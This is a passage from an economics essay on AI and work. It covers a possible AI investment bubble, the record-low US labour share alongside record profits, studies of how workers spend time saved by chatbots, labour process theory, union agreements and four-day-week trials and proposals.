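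The evidence so far fits early investment and a bubble about equally well, since revenue and spending both grow fast in either case. Oracle expects positive free cash flow again in 2028, and whether it achieves this will be an early test. The most useful figures would be how heavily customers use the data centres, what a three-year-old chip sells for, and how much of their spending OpenAI and Anthropic can cover from their own sales.

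A crash would ruin some investors but might not make AI much more expensive. If suppliers had to raise prices enough to collect $8.5 trillion instead of $3.6 trillion from the same number of customers, the physics calculation would cost about $5.50. Bankrupt owners might instead sell their chips cheaply, as Marx expected failing firms to do in a crisis, and the new owners could charge less.

### Labour's share and the record profits

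The share of income going to workers in American business outside farming fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. If that measure stays below half for the whole of 2026, the year will be the first such year since 1929.

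Baker (2026) calculates in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that after-tax profits reached 12.2 per cent of national output in the third quarter, up from 10.7 per cent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 per cent in 2000. These figures are evidence against a falling rate of profit for now, but they are not conclusive, because the rate of profit is measured against capital rather than output.

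Most of the fall in the US labour share came before AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). Even if AI caused the whole drop below the 54 to 57 per cent range, it would account for one to four percentage points of a fall of more than thirteen.

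AI can also lower the labour share without replacing anyone. If workers receive 53 of every 100 dollars of income, and chip-makers then earn an extra 2 dollars of profit, labour's share falls to 52 per cent although nobody's pay has changed. The building boom has this effect because the seller of a chip counts the whole price as income at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Total profits rise while spending is growing and could fall when it slows.

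Profits by industry partly fit this explanation. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, they rose 303 per cent in computers and electronics and 270 per cent in the information industry, while national output in current prices rose 53.5 per cent. But profits also rose 292 per cent in chemicals, which are mostly medicines, and 590 per cent in fossil fuels, so AI is only one of several causes.

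There is no sign yet in productivity figures that AI has replaced a large part of US labour. Output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If firms had produced the same output with a tenth less labour, output per hour would have risen by about 11 per cent.

Baker estimates that annual profits have risen by $460 billion since late 2024, an increase equal to about 3 per cent of what employers spend on pay and benefits. Whatever caused the rise, the same money could have paid to shorten every worker's 38-hour week by just over an hour, with no loss of weekly pay, and to hire people for the missing hours.

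## What workers do with the time AI saves, 2022–2026

Danish workers who use AI chatbots save a little over an hour a week, and few of them spend it on leisure. The rise in American profits could have paid for shortening the workweek by about the same amount. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including programming, marketing, office work and teaching. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The economists linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

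Users reported saving an average of 3 per cent of their working time, or 67 minutes of a 37-hour week. Those who had saved any time also said what they did with it.

| Occupation | Working time saved | Did other tasks | Did more of the same task | Took more breaks | Had more leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 6.1% | 86% | 34% | 9% | 8% |
| Software development | 5.6% | 84% | 37% | 8% | 8% |
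| Customer service | 3.0% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | 86% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| Teaching | 0.7% | 85% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 85% | 29% | 7% | 6% |

People could give more than one answer, and the survey counted people rather than minutes. Someone who spent 50 saved minutes on another task and five on a longer coffee break would count once under each answer.

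Official records support the survey. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT came out. Users earned 4 to 9 per cent more, but this gap existed before they had chatbots. Neither their pay nor their recorded hours changed afterwards, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. If users had taken all their saved time as shorter paid hours, those hours would have fallen by 3 per cent. The economists would probably have detected that, but they could have missed a fall half that size.

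Employers did not use the time saved to employ fewer people either. Young people's employment fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. So the time saved did not result in fewer jobs, higher pay or a shorter week. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) attributed this to modest time savings and "weak wage pass-through", meaning little of the gain reached workers as pay.

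Some of the time went into work that AI had created. Among users whose employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent had taken on entirely new tasks. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI output or making sure AI was used according to the rules. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also had extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with pupils who used it.

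Workers estimated their own time savings, and their estimates may be too high. The records of hours also would not show when an employee finishes early but waits at a desk until five, or answers messages at night without pay. The data end in December 2024, before AI systems could do a day's programming on their own. The results describe what happened to small savings, which an employer could easily overlook.

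### Free time at the desk

Korean workers seem to have kept more of the time. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 of them for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. People who had used AI at work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week, though around half of them had saved almost no time.

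Suh and Oh also asked people how much they now produced, taking their output before AI as 100. Those who saved more time did not produce more. The correlation was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. They concluded that workers mainly took the saving as "on-the-job leisure". An employee might finish a report at three instead of four and relax for an hour.

They inferred this leisure from the missing output, but workers might instead have used the hour to improve the report or help a colleague. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they began using AI. That is odd for a tool that saves time and suggests that some were guessing, and guesses weaken a correlation even between things that are connected.

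If Suh and Oh are right, AI has given some workers free time that their employers have not noticed. The time is paid, so it is better than unemployment. But a worker who has to stay in the office can't use it to collect a child from school, and the time lasts only until a manager finds more work to fill it.

People who use AI for their own purposes have no manager deciding how they spend the time it saves. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) examines the internet browsing of American households, which mostly used ChatGPT for things like education and looking for jobs. After adopting it, they spent as much time as before on productive websites and more on leisure ones. The researchers infer that ChatGPT made the productive tasks quicker. Because browsing records cover only time online, some of the extra online leisure may have replaced offline leisure.

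### Longer and fuller days

American time diaries suggest the opposite of the Korean survey. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used a government survey in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. They ranked occupations by how far AI could help with or take over their tasks, and compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. Relative to people in an occupation a quarter of the way up the ranking, those three-quarters of the way up gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure.

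That is more than a tenth of the average working week in the sample, and seems too large to be the effect of ChatGPT alone. Jiang and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of organisations were using generative AI in 2023. If only people at those organisations worked longer, each would have had to add about 11 hours a week. Many people used ChatGPT even though their employer hadn't adopted it, which would lower that figure. But other things also changed between the two years, such as some companies calling staff back to the office, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with.

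Jiang and colleagues also used patents to measure how AI's relevance to each occupation changed from 2004 to 2023. In this analysis, the same step up the ranking was associated with 1.15 more hours of work a week, after they adjusted for permanent differences between occupations. They found no sign that the remaining staff were covering for dismissed colleagues. But the diaries do not record whether anyone used AI, so neither estimate shows that users worked longer than non-users in the same job.

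The Danish study did compare users with non-users, and found no difference in how their hours changed. The comparison could miss a change that affected both groups equally, but the 11 Danish occupations accounted for a steady 20 per cent of all hours worked in the country before and after ChatGPT, so a large increase across both groups is unlikely. Hours may also have changed differently in Denmark and the United States, since Danish workers have much stronger unions.

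People can also work more without working longer hours. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye observed employees there for eight months and interviewed more than 40 of them. She told Counts, a writer for Berkeley's business school, that AI had intensified their work in three ways. They took on tasks that other people used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent instructions to AI during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also worked on several tasks at once, reviewing code for one while AI worked on another.

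Managers often had not asked for this extra work. People enjoyed being able to do more, but when they looked back over a longer period, some felt busier and less able to stop thinking about work. Ye expects this effort to become the new standard. For example, if an employee produces two reports a week out of enthusiasm, the manager may start to expect two every week.

The study covers one company, whose staff probably like new technology more than most workers do. As the interview describes their fieldwork, Ranganathan and Ye did not measure hours or output, so it can explain how work might expand but not how often it does. It also helps explain the Danish answers, because if a chatbot makes it easy to begin another task, people can fill a saved hour with work before anyone has decided how to use it.

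### Seven hours a week in science

The Danish savings may have been too small and scattered to turn into time off. Scientists report much larger savings. In a survey of 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), the average was nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research.

One reason is that AI also gave them more to do. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. A biologist who used to think of one promising experiment a month may now have five, and each still needs weeks in the laboratory. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

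Checking AI's output also takes up some of the saved time. Of the scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already exclude checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it has just over five left.

Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI, and nobody timed the scientists. But even if the true saving is only half the reported figure, it is still about three times the Danish average. Scientists also have more say than most employees over how they spend their day, so pressure from managers can't be the whole explanation. Many want to answer the questions they study, and they also compete for grants, jobs and priority, so a scientist who takes Friday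 off may see someone else publish first.

### Who controls the saved time

An employer buys a person's time and then has to get work out of it. Labour process theory, which grew out of Marx's chapters on the factory, studies how employers do this. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces the theory's main ideas. Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, in which supervisors watch workers closely and leave them little choice, from "responsible autonomy", in which employers give workers freedom and rely on them to use it for the firm. Richard Edwards added technical control, in which the machinery sets the pace. Michael Burawoy worked in a machine shop and found that the men pushed themselves because they had made a game of beating their quotas.

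The jobs that the journalist Sarah O'Connor describes in her book *We Are Not Machines* involve both direct control and machine pacing. *What are we building?*, Flanagan's (2026) review of the book, quotes an Amazon warehouse worker: "The robot is moving and you have to move with the robot." Affan, in Costa Rica, checks videos of Amazon workers putting items on shelves. He watches about 1,200 ten-second clips in a nine-hour shift, or one every 27 seconds, and has to be right 99.9 per cent of the time, which allows him roughly one mistake a shift.

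If software halved the number of clips that needed a human check, Affan would still work his full nine hours, because Amazon could give him clips from a second warehouse. The system counts everything he does, so he could not keep the saved time for himself the way the Korean office workers may have.

Monitoring may also lengthen the working day. Jiang and colleagues found that when offices closed in 2020, among jobs that people could do from home, hours rose more in those that AI could monitor. The link between AI and long hours was also stronger where a few employers dominated hiring and workers had few alternatives. Both results fit the idea that bargaining power affects who gets the saved time, though neither shows what any particular employer did.

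The employees Ye observed had responsible autonomy. Nobody set their pace, and they chose to work during lunch breaks, much as Burawoy's machinists chased their quotas. O'Connor found that software engineers generally welcome AI because they can decide how to use it and care more about solving problems than typing code. Translators had less choice. Many now correct machine translations, and one told O'Connor that this takes "more cognitive effort, not less" than translating from scratch.

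In the Danish survey, software developers saved 5.6 per cent of their time, nearly twice the average, yet only 8 per cent of those who saved time had more leisure. Being able to choose which AI system to use for a feature doesn't give developers control over their hours, because the company usually decides how many features they must finish and by when.

Both kinds of supervising worker in Marx's Fragment now exist. Affan resembles the factory hands whose pace the machine sets. An engineer who tells several AI agents what to build, reads their code and sends some of it back is closer to the "watchman and regulator", who directs the process. So is the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva, who expects scientists to begin the day by reviewing work that agents did overnight, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*.

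Many scientists still do more than watch AI work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed expertise. Better models might reduce that share, but an engineer who needs half as long to supervise one agent can supervise two, which leaves her day as long as before.

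Unions have won some control over how employers use AI. In Sweden, where about 70 per cent of workers belong to a union, miners negotiated over self-driving trucks and made sure that a safety tracking system would not be used to discipline workers or speed them up. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Their agreement still allows AI, but it stops studios from treating an AI draft as source material and paying a writer a lower rate to revise it, which removed a financial reason to replace writers. As Flanagan describes them, neither agreement shortened the working week.

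### Four-day weeks

Some employers have shortened the week deliberately, mostly without relying on AI. In Britain's largest trial, 61 employers with about 2,900 staff reduced working time without reducing pay in the second half of 2022. Most aimed for a four-day week and prepared by cutting meetings and reorganising work. The average week fell from 38 hours to 34, so many people did not get a full day off. After the trial, 56 of the employers kept the shorter week.

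Among the firms that supplied figures, revenue rose by an average of 1.4 per cent during the trial, while prices in Britain rose faster. The organisers took the increase as a good sign, but revenue is a poor measure of output for a charity or a firm with long contracts. The figures suggest that most of these employers could manage with fewer hours, but not that their staff produced as much as before.

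The employers in the British trial had volunteered, so they probably expected the shorter week to work. Firms that run a night shift or charge clients by the hour had less reason to join. The trial also had no comparison group. In 2025 Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published a study comparing 141 organisations in six countries that had cut hours with 12 that had kept their usual hours. People at the 141 organisations worked about five hours a week less and reported less burnout and better health than people at the other 12. This is better evidence that shorter hours are good for workers, but the organisations still chose whether to take part.

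In the Danish workplaces, people saved a few minutes here and there and then found something to do with them. Employers in the trials reversed this usual order by promising the time off first, which gave everyone a reason to find the savings. Robert Gardner's weavers had responded to a shorter day in the same way in 1844.

Unions have sometimes extended shorter hours beyond volunteers. In Iceland, trials between 2015 and 2019 cut the working week of about 2,500 public employees from 40 hours to 35 or 36 at full pay, and unions then negotiated smaller cuts for much of the workforce. In 2018 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall won its members the right to work 28 hours a week for up to two years, for less pay. Some shift workers and carers could also take eight extra days off instead of a bonus.

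### Why most employers keep the five-day week

A saving of 67 minutes is about a seventh of what a four-day week requires. The saving also varies between departments. If marketing saves 6 per cent of its time and accounts saves less than 2, letting only one department leave early will draw complaints from the other.

Larger savings would remove that obstacle but make it more tempting to use the time differently. Suppose an office has ten employees who each cost £40,000 a year, and AI saves a fifth of their time.

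| What the employer does | Annual wage bill | Output | Working week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone on five days | £400,000 | 25% higher | 5 days |
| Dismisses two people | £320,000 | as before | 5 days for the other eight |
| Gives everyone a day off at full pay | £400,000 | as before | 4 days |

The four-day week costs the employer £80,000 a year more than dismissing two people. Shorter hours can also save money, because contented staff are less likely to resign. But if replacing someone costs £20,000, the shorter week would have to prevent four resignations a year in an office of ten to make up the difference. That could happen in a business that loses staff constantly, but most businesses would do better to dismiss people or sell more. Marx reached the same conclusion about the employer with four spinners.

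But an employer may already have ruled out dismissals because staff are hard to find or the owner does not want to lose them. If that employer can't sell more either, giving staff the saved fifth of the week as a day off costs nothing. A firm that competes for scarce engineers may also offer Fridays off instead of a pay rise. Both kinds of firm are more likely to volunteer for a four-day-week trial than a call centre with plenty of applicants.

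An employee who wants to work less usually can't arrange it alone. A programmer who stops working on Fridays looks slow beside colleagues who use AI to do more, but not if the whole team stops too. Firms that compete for customers face the same problem, which is one reason people who want a shorter week turn to unions and laws.

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed that governments encourage employers and unions to voluntarily try a 32-hour week at full pay with the same output, and to make it permanent if it works. This would give workers the whole saving, as in the table's last row. The employer in the example would therefore need about £80,000 a year in subsidies, or some other reason, to prefer it to dismissing two people.

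A 2024 bill from the American senator Bernie Sanders would lower the standard workweek from 40 hours to 32 over four years, with overtime pay beyond that and no cut in weekly wages. In October 2025, he presented the idea as a response to AI. Spain's government proposed a smaller cut, from 40 hours to 37.5, but the lower house of parliament rejected its bill in September 2025.

Cutting a 40-hour week to 32 hours at the same weekly wage raises the cost of an hour's work by 25 per cent. If people produce as much in the shorter week, as many in the trials seem to have done, employers lose nothing. Where people can't, as in a nursing home or a shop that has to stay open, the employer must hire more people or find a machine. Software that costs £22 for every hour of work it replaces is not worth buying when a worker costs £20 an hour, but is worth buying when the worker costs £25. The Factory Acts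 pushed woollen mills towards piecing machines in the same way.
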